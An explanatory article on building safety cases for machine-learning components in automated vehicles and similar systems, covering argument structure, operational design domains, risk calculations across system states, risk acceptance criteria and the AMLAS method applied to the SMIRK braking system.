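# Safety cases for machine-learning components: how performance is tied to a claim of acceptable safety

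## What is a safety case, and what does it say about a machine-learning component?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft, and now also write them for systems that partly rely on machine learning (ML), such as cars that brake for pedestrians or software that looks for cancer in X-ray images. The people who decide whether such a system may go into service (a regulator, a customer, the developer's own management) read the safety case to see what argument and evidence they are relying on.

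The word "acceptably" is there because no engineer can promise that an accident will never happen. A safety case therefore needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much remaining risk is tolerable. The stated environment matters just as much, because an argument that a car is safe enough on dry city streets doesn't show that it is safe enough on a snowy mountain pass.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, treats the safety case as one kind of assurance case, a format engineers also use for properties such as security. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says that an assurance case should report known deficiencies and the limits of its validity alongside favourable results, and that its owners should keep it up to date until the system is retired.

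### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians on crossings". Evidence is material that people can inspect, such as test results, design analyses and field records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Most claims are too broad to settle with a single test, so the author breaks them into smaller claims until evidence bears on each one directly. Context specifies the conditions under which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement the author knowingly leaves unsupported.

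A very short safety case for an invented automated car could run like this:

- Top claim: the car is acceptably safe for pedestrians at marked crossings.
- Context: city streets, daylight, dry weather, speeds up to 50 km/h.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard that the analysts found.
- Assumption: the analysts found every credible hazard.
- Sub-claim 1: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian on the crossing no more often than the target allows.
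  - Sub-claim 1a: from 50 metres away, the detection component finds pedestrians on or close to the crossing. Evidence: results on recorded images and on a test track.
  - Sub-claim 1b: the brakes stop the car within the remaining distance. Evidence: brake tests.
- Sub-claim 2: the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there no more often than the target allows. Evidence: logs of supervised drives.

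Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer might ask whether the recorded images show the kind of streets described in the context. She might also notice that the argument leaves out the software that turns a detection into a brake command, so the car could still drive through the crossing even if sub-claims 1a and 1b are both true.

Engineers usually draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Claims ("goals") go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, and references to evidence ("solutions") in circles. Solid-headed arrows show support, and hollow-headed arrows attach context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) explicitly warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument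 is true.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, follow the computer scientist John Rushby in wanting every step between claims to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. They allow inductive reasoning, such as generalising from test results, only at the bottom, where evidence supports the smallest claims. The invented example is not deductive at sub-claim 1 because of the missing software.

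### Hazard, risk and operational design domain

A hazard is a system condition that can lead to harm. The textbook chapter *Safety*, last updated in 2024, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This hazard may not cause an accident, because the pavement may be empty. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and engineers commonly rank hazards by multiplying the two, often using rough categories instead of exact numbers.

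Analysts can look for hazards by working forward from a possible mistake, such as a wrong prediction, to its possible consequences. They can also work back from a hazard to its causes, which for the robot include a wrong output from the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller and a fault in the brakes. Neither method guarantees a complete list, so the assumption in the example above is one of its weaker points.

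The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as road types, weather and light. For a learned component, it also describes the inputs to expect. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, says that one of the key requirements for an ODD is a careful account of how often different inputs occur. For example, an ODD that only lists rain as a permitted condition is of limited use if nobody knows how often it rains.

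### Model, component and system

Pai works with an aircraft emergency braking system that detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. Pre-processing software converts video from a forward-facing camera into images the neural network can use, and the network classifies each image as containing a sign or not. Post-processing software collects twelve of these results and confirms the sign if enough are positive. A controller then alerts the crew.

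The ML model is the neural network alone, a mathematical function from images to answers. The ML component is the model and the processing before and after it, treated as one part of the system. The system also includes the camera and the controller. Where the component ends is partly a matter of choice. An earlier description of the same braking system put the confirmation step in the controller. The choice affects the component's performance figures, because a component that includes the confirmation step can nearly always confirm the sign even if its network misses it in some images.

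A miss by the component does not by itself cause an accident. In this example the pilots look for the signs themselves, and the alert is there in case they are distracted. A component with the same miss rate would contribute far more risk in an aircraft with nobody watching. This is what engineers mean when they call safety a property of the system.

Making a system more reliable does not always make it safer. The *Safety* chapter uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even with thin walls. Similarly, an ML team that works only on its model's accuracy can make failures rarer without making them less harmful.

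### Why checking code against a specification does not carry over

Aviation has one of the strictest versions of conventional software assurance. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, trace the code back to the requirements, and test it against them. Pai explains that they don't set a failure rate for software, as they would for hardware, but look for development errors and correct them, with more rigour when the possible consequences are more severe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure of software certified in this way. That is a strong record, but it doesn't count crashes in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement.

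The procedure depends on a specification detailed enough to check code against. Nobody can write one that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is largely why developers use machine learning for such tasks. They supply examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples well. An inspector reading the weights won't find a line that implements "detect people in wheelchairs". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, an aviation report on neural networks, to the effect that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical.

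*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic, which overstates the problem for the components at issue here. Pai points out that a trained network that does not keep learning in use is a fixed function. It returns the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image, so its errors are repeatable, but nobody has a list of the images that cause them.

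Some errors are to be expected. The training data cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the network has to generalise to the rest. If f is the learned function and g the true one, perfect generalisation would mean that f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the domain, and in practice f will usually differ from g somewhere. Pai therefore defines the model's probability of failure over the inputs that it meets:

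P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

Here e(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and p(x) is the probability that x turns up in operation. The only probability in this formula is p(x), which depends on where the model is used. Suppose a detector gets 2% of images wrong in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain. If it rains heavily 5% of the time and is dry otherwise, the overall error rate is 2.9%. In a city with heavy rain 30% of the time, the same detector with the same weights has an error rate of 7.4%.

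The overall rate also doesn't show where the errors are. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore argues against a single global failure probability. It divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations (two values each for rain, wind and time of day give eight) and estimates the probability of correct behaviour in each. It uses "reliability" only for that probability and "performance" for task measures such as recall.

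The older standards are still useful for some ML components. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that researchers have shown some ML applications, such as classifying runway signs, to be compatible with conventional aviation processes up to assurance level C, the middle of five levels. At the more critical levels, the usual verification methods are insufficient. An earlier gap analysis from the aviation industry, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examines how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. For road vehicles, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a similar gap in functional safety standards and mentions proposals to adapt ISO 26262, the main such standard for cars.

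*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines nearly every premise of the traditional safety case. The paper is mainly about generative and frontier models, whose capabilities developers discover after training and which a supplier may update without notice. A frozen pedestrian detector has a known task and place in the system, but it also lacks a behavioural specification, and that alone prevents developers from tracing requirements to code.

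### Counting errors

Without a specification to check the model against, developers measure how often it is right on test data not used in training. In a hypothetical test, they might run a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the image | 950 true positives | 50 false negatives |
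| No pedestrian in the image | 90 false positives | 8,910 true negatives |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, or 950 / (950 + 50) = 95%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share it fails to find, 50 / 1,000 = 5%. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, 950 / (950 + 90), or about 91%. In the invented safety case, misses are relevant to sub-claim 1 (failing to brake) and false positives to sub-claim 2 (braking when no one is there). Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98.6% here, but it is a poor guide because a detector that never reported a pedestrian would still score 90%.

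These figures depend on the test set as well as the model. Suppose only one image in a hundred on real streets contains a pedestrian, and the detector's error rates stay the same. In 10,000 images, it would find 95 of the 100 pedestrians and raise 99 false alarms (1% of the 9,900 empty images). Recall would still be 95%, but precision would fall from 91% to 49%.

### From a test score to a safety claim

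A recall of 95% describes how a network performs on a collection of 10,000 images, while the top claim of a safety case is about a car on a street with people on it. Salay and colleagues illustrate this gap with two sample claims from an existing safety case template. The system-level claim is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other claim is that YOLOv3, an object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Both claims are illustrations, not measurements. The template has no steps to show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate, so a reader cannot tell whether 87% is high enough.

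The safety case has to supply those steps. One step relates errors in single images to a whole encounter. A car approaching a crossing records many images of the same pedestrian, so a single miss may do no harm. But errors can also cluster. If the network misses her because of her dark coat, it will probably miss her in the next image too. Another step separates hazardous misses from harmless ones. As Salay and colleagues point out, failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while the same error far away may be benign, and ordinary recall gives both the same weight. For a car waiting to turn left, the dangerous case is errors about an oncoming vehicle in several successive images at the moment when the car could pull out.

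The wording of the requirement also changes as it is passed down to the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from a requirement that the component identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. If 10% is the wrong figure, the model could pass every test of its boxes and the car could still be unsafe. The tests would not reveal the mistake, because testers measure the boxes against that same figure. Somebody has to justify the figure separately, based on the car's speed, its brakes and the layout of the crossing.

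## What makes a system state acceptable, and how is that argued?

When the camera is dirty or the sun is low, the car's pedestrian detector in the invented safety case will miss more people than it did in tests. Sometimes the car will detect this and slow down or stop, and sometimes it will continue at full speed. The safety case has to cover all of these conditions before the car goes on sale.

Engineers have no settled term for a condition that passes this test. They write about safe operation, degraded modes and fallback, and about hazardous states when a condition fails it. The adjectives vary too. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which sets out a vocabulary of risk for automated driving, treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms. An acceptable state is one whose remaining risk the safety case argues to be tolerable, and the argument has to supply four things about it:

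- the condition under which the system enters it
- how often that happens and how long the state lasts
- what the system does while in it
- the risk that remains.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail. The shuttle lowers its maximum speed and relies on its short-range sensors to take the passengers somewhere safe. The example gives the entry condition and the behaviour, but the developer still has to find out how often the long-range sensors fail and how long the slow journey takes, and show that the lower speed is low enough. Suppose the short-range sensors see 15 metres ahead, the shuttle reacts in half a second and it brakes at 4 m/s². It stops in about 7 metres from 20 km/h, but needs about 31 metres from 50 km/h, so at the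 higher speed it would hit a stationary obstacle first detected at 15 metres.

Stopping seems to be the safest fallback. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" when a failure prevents the system from driving or when the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain. The vehicle slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s², and may set off again only after self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

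But a stationary vehicle can be in danger. Hawkins and colleagues mention a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there and gets hit by the driver behind. Another of their examples is a drone that a storm has blown out to sea, where landing may no longer be suitable. Engineers therefore can't assume that a fallback state has zero risk just because they designed it to limit risk.

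### Adding up the risk

If each state has a steady rate of harm, the risk of the whole system is a weighted sum:

R = Σ P(s) · h(s), summed over all states s

Here P(s) is the share of operating time that the system spends in state s, and h(s) is the rate of harm in that state, for example in deaths per hour. The states must not overlap, and their shares must add up to 1. The figures below are for a hypothetical automated car.

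| State | Share of time | Deaths per hour in the state | Contribution to R | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.97 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.97 × 10⁻⁷ | 43% |
| Detected degradation | 0.029 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 13% |
| Undetected degradation | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 44% |
| Total | 1 | | 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

In an average hour, this car spends 3.6 seconds in undetected degradation, which accounts for 44% of the risk. If a better runtime monitor detected the degradation for half of that time, R would fall to about 1.77 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers would have to roughly halve the harm rate in normal operation to get the same improvement.

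0.001 is also the hardest number in the table to measure, because the car doesn't detect these periods while they are happening. If the true share is 0.003, and the engineers have been counting the other 0.002 as normal operation, R is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, almost twice the figure in their safety case.

The share of time also does not show how long each episode lasts. A share of 0.001 could mean a lapse of 3.6 seconds every hour or one hour every thousand hours. A 3.6-second lapse may end before anyone steps into the road, but a car whose detector fails for an hour will pass many crossings in that time. If the harm rate changes with the length of the episode, the engineers need to split the state into several.

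Harm can also happen while the system changes state. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers taking over from an automated car have needed around 35 seconds to steady the steering. At 100 km/h, the car covers almost a kilometre in that time. Suppose the invented car hands over to its driver once every 100 hours, and one handover in 100,000 is fatal. That adds 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as much as undetected degradation. The three rows above leave out the handover, but engineers can treat it as a state of its own or add a separate term for it.

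### Three ways to judge the same state

Whether 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ is tolerable depends on the risk acceptance criterion. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), a survey of work on automated driving, lists half a dozen criteria in use across industries. Most of the debate is about three approaches: an absolute target, a comparison with human drivers or an existing system, and a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable. The invented car's state of detected degradation shows how much the choice matters.

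An absolute target sets a maximum rate of harm. The European Union lets manufacturers define their own criteria, but in a footnote it suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative overall figure for bringing automated vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change this figure.

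The invented car misses that target by a factor of more than two. Whether detected degradation is acceptable depends on how the engineers apply the target. The state contributes 0.29 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit on its own. But normal operation contributes another 0.97 × 10⁻⁷, so the two together exceed the limit even if undetected failures never occur. If the engineers require 10⁻⁷ within each state, and not only on average, detected degradation exceeds the limit by a factor of ten.

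A comparative criterion requires a system to be at least as safe as what it replaces. For automated driving, this usually means a "positive risk balance", which is fewer crashes or less harm than with human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on the same roads (another invented figure). The car as a whole then passes comfortably, but in detected degradation it is twice as dangerous as the average human driver, so it would fail a state-by-state comparison. However, the detector may degrade mainly in heavy rain, when humans also drive worse. If human drivers cause 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour in heavy rain, the degraded car is safer than they are.

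The baseline therefore has to come from the conditions in which the system will operate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both the EU rules and UN Regulation 157, an international regulation on automated driving, use human performance as the baseline, but that only the EU rules tie the criterion to the particular system's operational design domain (ODD).

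A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers the engineers choose. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. According to Hawkins and colleagues, no option got a majority. They also describe a proposal to judge the car scenario by scenario instead of by its overall average, so that the risk is spread more fairly. For example, a car could kill fewer people overall but more cyclists, and still have a positive risk balance based on total deaths.

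The third criterion, which British health and safety law is built around, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the test to a 1949 court ruling in a case against the National Coal Board. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1m would be grossly disproportionate if it only spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. The test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an operator may have to adopt a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits.

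Under ALARP, engineers can't judge detected degradation by its harm rate alone. They also have to consider what else they could do to reduce the risk. Suppose a heated sensor cover would cut the share of time in that state from 2.9% to 0.9%, with the car operating normally during the time saved. That would prevent 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, or about five deaths over ten years in a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year. If the cover cost £200 a car, or £2m for the fleet, the manufacturer would have a hard time arguing that the cost was grossly disproportionate. At £50,000 a car, or £500m, it might succeed, and the state could then be acceptable without any change to the car.

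In most cases inspectors don't do such sums. HSE expects operators to follow recognised good practice, meaning measures it has accepted as satisfying the law. For a new technology, good practice may be missing or incomplete. The operator should then follow whatever exists and compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. Much machine learning is probably in this position. As of June 2025, HSE was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change its principles for deciding which risks are tolerable.

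Since the same state can pass under one criterion and fail under another, developers should choose the criterion before they calculate the risk. Otherwise they can pick whichever one their system meets. It also matters who chooses. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) discusses an industry white paper that calls a risk acceptable if it is acceptable to the company developing the vehicle and also meets legal and social criteria. It objects that such definitions seem to give developers a disproportionate say. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that a car's passengers and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build the car judge whether it is acceptable. They want developers to document and communicate the basis of that judgement.

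### The safe operating concept

SACE, from the University of York, is a method for building the safety case of a whole autonomous system. It covers requirements down to the level of subsystems, and the AMLAS guidance covers learned components. Developers using SACE first describe where the system will operate, then identify the situations in which a decision could lead to harm.

At each decision point, developers combine the actual state of the environment with the system's belief about it and the action the system then takes. For example, if a robot detects an object in its path and changes course, the outcome is safe. If it doesn't detect the object and continues at the same speed, it collides. If it stops and waits, it may block the way for others. Developers record each dangerous combination as a hazardous scenario made up of the task, the state of the environment and the decision. They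 leave out the robot's belief because a wrong belief is only a possible cause of the bad decision.

Next, the engineers write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep the risk from those scenarios low enough. It defines "sufficiently safe" and sets safety requirements for the whole system. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Because this requirement describes the car's visible behaviour, the engineers can decide later how much the detector and the brakes must each contribute. They calculate the distance from assumptions about braking and road friction, and must check those assumptions too.

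The concept may also include a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies after a failure or whenever else full operation would be unsafe. At emergency roadworks, for example, a car could keep driving itself at a lower speed, keep its speed but only hold its lane while the driver does the rest, or combine both restrictions. The safety case then has to argue that, for every hazardous scenario, the risk is low enough if the system follows the concept.

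One of the guidance's own examples shows why the restrictions need scrutiny. An automated insulin pump that loses contact with the hospital's records system might be barred from changing the infusion rate until the connection returns or a nurse or doctor steps in. This seemingly cautious fallback could cause a hazardous scenario that Hawkins and colleagues describe elsewhere for the same kind of pump, in which the patient's blood sugar rises and the pump keeps the rate unchanged. Holding the rate may be acceptable for ten minutes on a ward where staff respond quickly but dangerous overnight, so the developer can't justify the fallback without limiting how long it lasts.

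The safety case also has to cover time spent outside the intended conditions. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four states by whether the system is inside or outside its operating domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Autonomous operation outside the domain carries increased risk and should be brief, and the system should never switch from manual to autonomous operation there. In other situations, the developers define a minimum risk strategy, such as returning to the domain, handing over to a human, or entering a safe mode, as spacecraft do when they point their solar panels at the sun and wait for commands.

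The guidance gives developers a thorough account of when the system enters a state and what it does there, but the other two parts of the argument are less complete. Hawkins and colleagues leave the meaning of "sufficiently safe" out of scope and assume that an acceptable definition exists. Developers who follow every step therefore still have to look elsewhere for a risk acceptance criterion and for data on how often each state occurs.

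### How a learned component helps bring about a hazardous state

While SACE starts from the whole system, *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) starts from the learned component's outputs and works upwards. It sorts the ways an output can contribute to a hazardous state into four modes, depending on whether the output is accurate or in error and whether the component is performing as its developers expected from validation.

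An accurate output can still be hazardous, because the limits for accuracy and safety are set separately. Suppose a component measures the distance to the lane marking, and its output counts as accurate if it is within 20 cm and meets its requirement if it is within 30 cm. On a narrow road, the car may only be safe if the error is below 15 cm. An error of 18 cm is then accurate but unsafe. An error of 25 cm is inaccurate and unsafe, though it still meets the requirement, and an error of 35 cm exceeds all three limits.

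Smith and colleagues illustrate the four modes with these cases:

- Expected and accurate: a lane-keeping component correctly measures its distance to a lane marking that roadworkers have removed but that is still visible, and the car drifts into the next lane.
- Expected with error: small errors from the sensors and their placement add up, the component places the lane boundary too far away, and the car leaves its lane.
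- Unexpected and accurate: a drone has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It does so when another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, but the rules of the air require both to bank right.
- Unexpected with error: a pedestrian detector with good average results misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car doesn't brake.

The accurate modes are a problem for anyone who relies on performance measures, because a test that compares the output with the visible marking would score the first case as correct. The engineers would probably count that time as normal operation in the risk sum, although the car is in a hazardous state. To correct this, they would have to return to the hazard analysis and add old lane markings to the training and test data.

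This kind of prevention works best for the expected modes, since the developers know what to look for. For the unexpected ones, Smith and colleagues rely more on the rest of the system, such as runtime monitors or a second component that does the same job in a different way. Their argument for the first mode requires developers to show that each accurate output is harmless, or that the system masks it when it crosses the safety threshold. The second option depends on an explicit assumption that the system can detect the crossing, which is a strong assumption for a lane marking that looks real.

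The four modes are a guide for finding problems, and the paper doesn't test them on a working system. It doesn't present its list of modes or causes as complete, and it leaves open how to set the safety thresholds. The modes have no probabilities attached, so although they can help engineers find a state they had overlooked, the share of time the system spends in that state and the rate of harm there have to come from elsewhere.

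### A platoon that estimates its own state

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) let the system estimate which state it is in. They simulate a platoon, a line of automated vehicles closely following a human-driven leader. A neural network reads traffic signs, including speed limits. They trained it on part of a German collection of more than 50,000 images in 43 categories.

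A monitor called SafeML compares each new image statistically with training images of the predicted sign and flags the image as unreliable if the difference is too large. A Bayesian network, which links variables through conditional probabilities, combines the predicted sign and the flag with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements. The network returns a probability for each of six states.

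| State | Recommended action | Sign reported as misread, no monitor | Image flagged | Image flagged and vehicle speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0, fully safe | Continue normally | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| S1, safe with uncertainty | Continue with caution and monitor | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| S2, warning | Drive cautiously | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| S3, elevated risk | Act at once, for example slow down | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
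| S4, high risk | Brake hard, activate fallback | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| S5, critical ML failure | Activate fallback, such as degraded adaptive cruise control | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The researchers first ran six cases without SafeML, three of which they describe as misread signs. In two of those three, "fully safe" was the most likely state at 0.42, the same as for correctly read signs when the vehicle kept to the limit. In the third, the vehicle was exceeding even the misread limit, and "elevated risk" was the most likely state at 0.32. The Bayesian network produces these results because it compares the vehicle's speed with the limit it receives, and without a monitor, nothing in its input indicates that the limit is wrong.

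The published details of the two cases are confusing, though. One lists a limit of 30 and a speed of 80 but labels the vehicle as below the limit. In the other, the true sign appears to show the same 60 km/h limit that the system used. The general point about misread signs doesn't depend on these cases, but they are weak evidence for it.

The monitor flagged eight of the ten cases reported with SafeML, and S5 was the most likely state in all eight. In six of them, its probability was 54% even though speed, spacing and sensing were all within their limits, so the flag alone was enough to change the result. In the other two, the vehicle was also speeding, and the probability of S5 fell to 42%. Some of that probability moved to S3 and S4, but the combined probability of the three most serious states also fell, from 88% to 83%, and "fully safe" became slightly more likely. A second problem should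 not make a vehicle look safer, so the network's conditional probabilities probably need revising.

Two of the eight flags were false alarms, where the neural network had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard this as harmless because the fallback is "non-disruptive", but that would need evidence. In the invented car above, the harm rate in detected degradation is ten times that in normal operation, so every extra 1% of driving time that false alarms move into that state adds 9 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor also sometimes misses unreliable inputs. In the two cases without a flag, the state probabilities were the same as they had been without SafeML.

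Ten cases can't show how common either kind of mistake would be, especially because the researchers chose mostly images that the neural network had misclassified. They also kept the spacing and sensor settings constant. Tests on real hardware are still to come.

The study has a larger gap as a safety argument. The 54% is the system's degree of belief about its state at one moment, not P(s), the share of operating time spent in that state, so it can't go into the risk sum. To use S5 in a safety case, a developer would need to know how often vehicles enter the fallback, how long they stay there and how often they crash while in it. Arshadizadeh and colleagues provide none of these figures and name no risk acceptance criterion. Their results show that the monitor can send a vehicle into fallback, but not that the vehicle is safer there than if it had carried on with the misread sign.

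## How does the AMLAS guidance build the argument?

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a system's safety case that covers its learned component. Once engineers have decided how the whole system must behave, they use AMLAS to show that the component meets its part of those requirements. Developers work through six stages while they build the component, and they return to an earlier stage if they find a problem in a later one. At the end of each stage, they fill in an argument pattern, a template in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the details of the particular system. The completed patterns together make up the component's safety case.

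| Stage | Main input | What the developers do | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which requirements fall to the component | The component satisfies the requirements allocated to it in the defined environment | The later stages supply it |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | These requirements are valid, and the model satisfies them | Results of expert reviews or simulations |
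| 3. Data | Model requirements | Specify, collect and check three data sets | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Justification report, data generation log, validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Model requirements, development data, internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and select one | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log, internal test results |
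| 5. Verification | Selected model, its requirements, unseen verification data | Test the model independently of its developers, or prove properties of it mathematically | The model satisfies each requirement | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Model, system safety requirements, operational scenarios | Integrate the model, test the system and plan for errors | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements inside the system | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour |

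Developers using AMLAS have to get the safety requirements for the whole system from another source, such as SACE. They also need a tolerable level of risk, which SACE doesn't supply.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not write it. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, and the researchers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They released the code, the 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes, and 185 GB of images, so outsiders can check the argument in unusual detail.

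SMIRK's radar tracks objects in front of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the component runs a neural network, a version of YOLOv5, on the latest camera image to check whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If all the checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

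Borg and colleagues chose a deliberately small operational design domain (ODD). The car drives on single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, at no more than 70 km/h, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and no dirt on the sensors. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

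### Deciding what the component is responsible for

SMIRK's system safety requirement is that the car brakes automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Participants in a hazard workshop identified two ways the car might violate it: by missing a pedestrian, or by braking for something that isn't a pedestrian (ghost braking). They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but easy to control because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Borg and colleagues allocated both hazards to the learned component.

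In other systems, the component may be less responsible for safety. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety requirements allocated to it should reflect any backup from conventional components and any oversight by people. For example, the requirements for software that looks for cancer in X-ray images depend on how closely an independent clinician examines its output. Developers should also consider that people may trust the software too readily.

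Stage 1 contains an explicit assumption that the system safety process identified the right requirements. The safety case for the whole car has to support this assumption.

Under the guidance, system safety requirements should state their risk acceptance criteria, but SMIRK's requirement gives no tolerable rate of missed pedestrians or ghost braking. Its "if and only if" wording permits no errors, a standard no learned detector can meet. The researchers therefore had no risk figure for working out how good the detector had to be.

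A wildfire alert service shows how allocation works when the system requirement does contain a number. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists one such satellite-based system, ACTIONS, among the method's published applications. Craft Prospect, which works on small satellites, applied AMLAS to a simulated version of the mission.

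Suppose such a service has to detect 95% of visible active fires, with a false alarm rate no worse than that of the existing service. If the learned component alone decides whether an image shows a fire, both requirements apply to it almost unchanged. But if 1% of correct detections are lost before they reach the fire service, the component has to find about 96% of the fires for the whole system to reach 95%. Somebody also has to measure the existing service's false alarm rate before the developers can test against it. The developers then have to divide the permitted false alarms between the component and anything else that can trigger an alert.

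### From a braking rule to numbers

In stage 2, developers translate the allocated requirements into ones they can test on the model. AMLAS always calls for two types. Performance requirements set values for measures such as the false negative rate. Robustness requirements cover how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, for example because of weather or sensor noise.

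Borg and colleagues first split the braking rule in two. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. They then set six performance requirements for objects within that four-second limit:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Its false negative rate within 50 metres is at most 7%.
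- Within 80 metres, it produces at most 0.1% false positives per image, or one in a thousand images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one of the five.
- It places pedestrians within 80 metres no more than 50 cm from their true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

Four robustness requirements extend this to every situation in the ODD and to pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. A person lying on the road is outside the scope.

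At 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so a range of 80 metres is just enough for a stationary pedestrian. The four-second limit comes from an earlier pedestrian detection system, and the researchers checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

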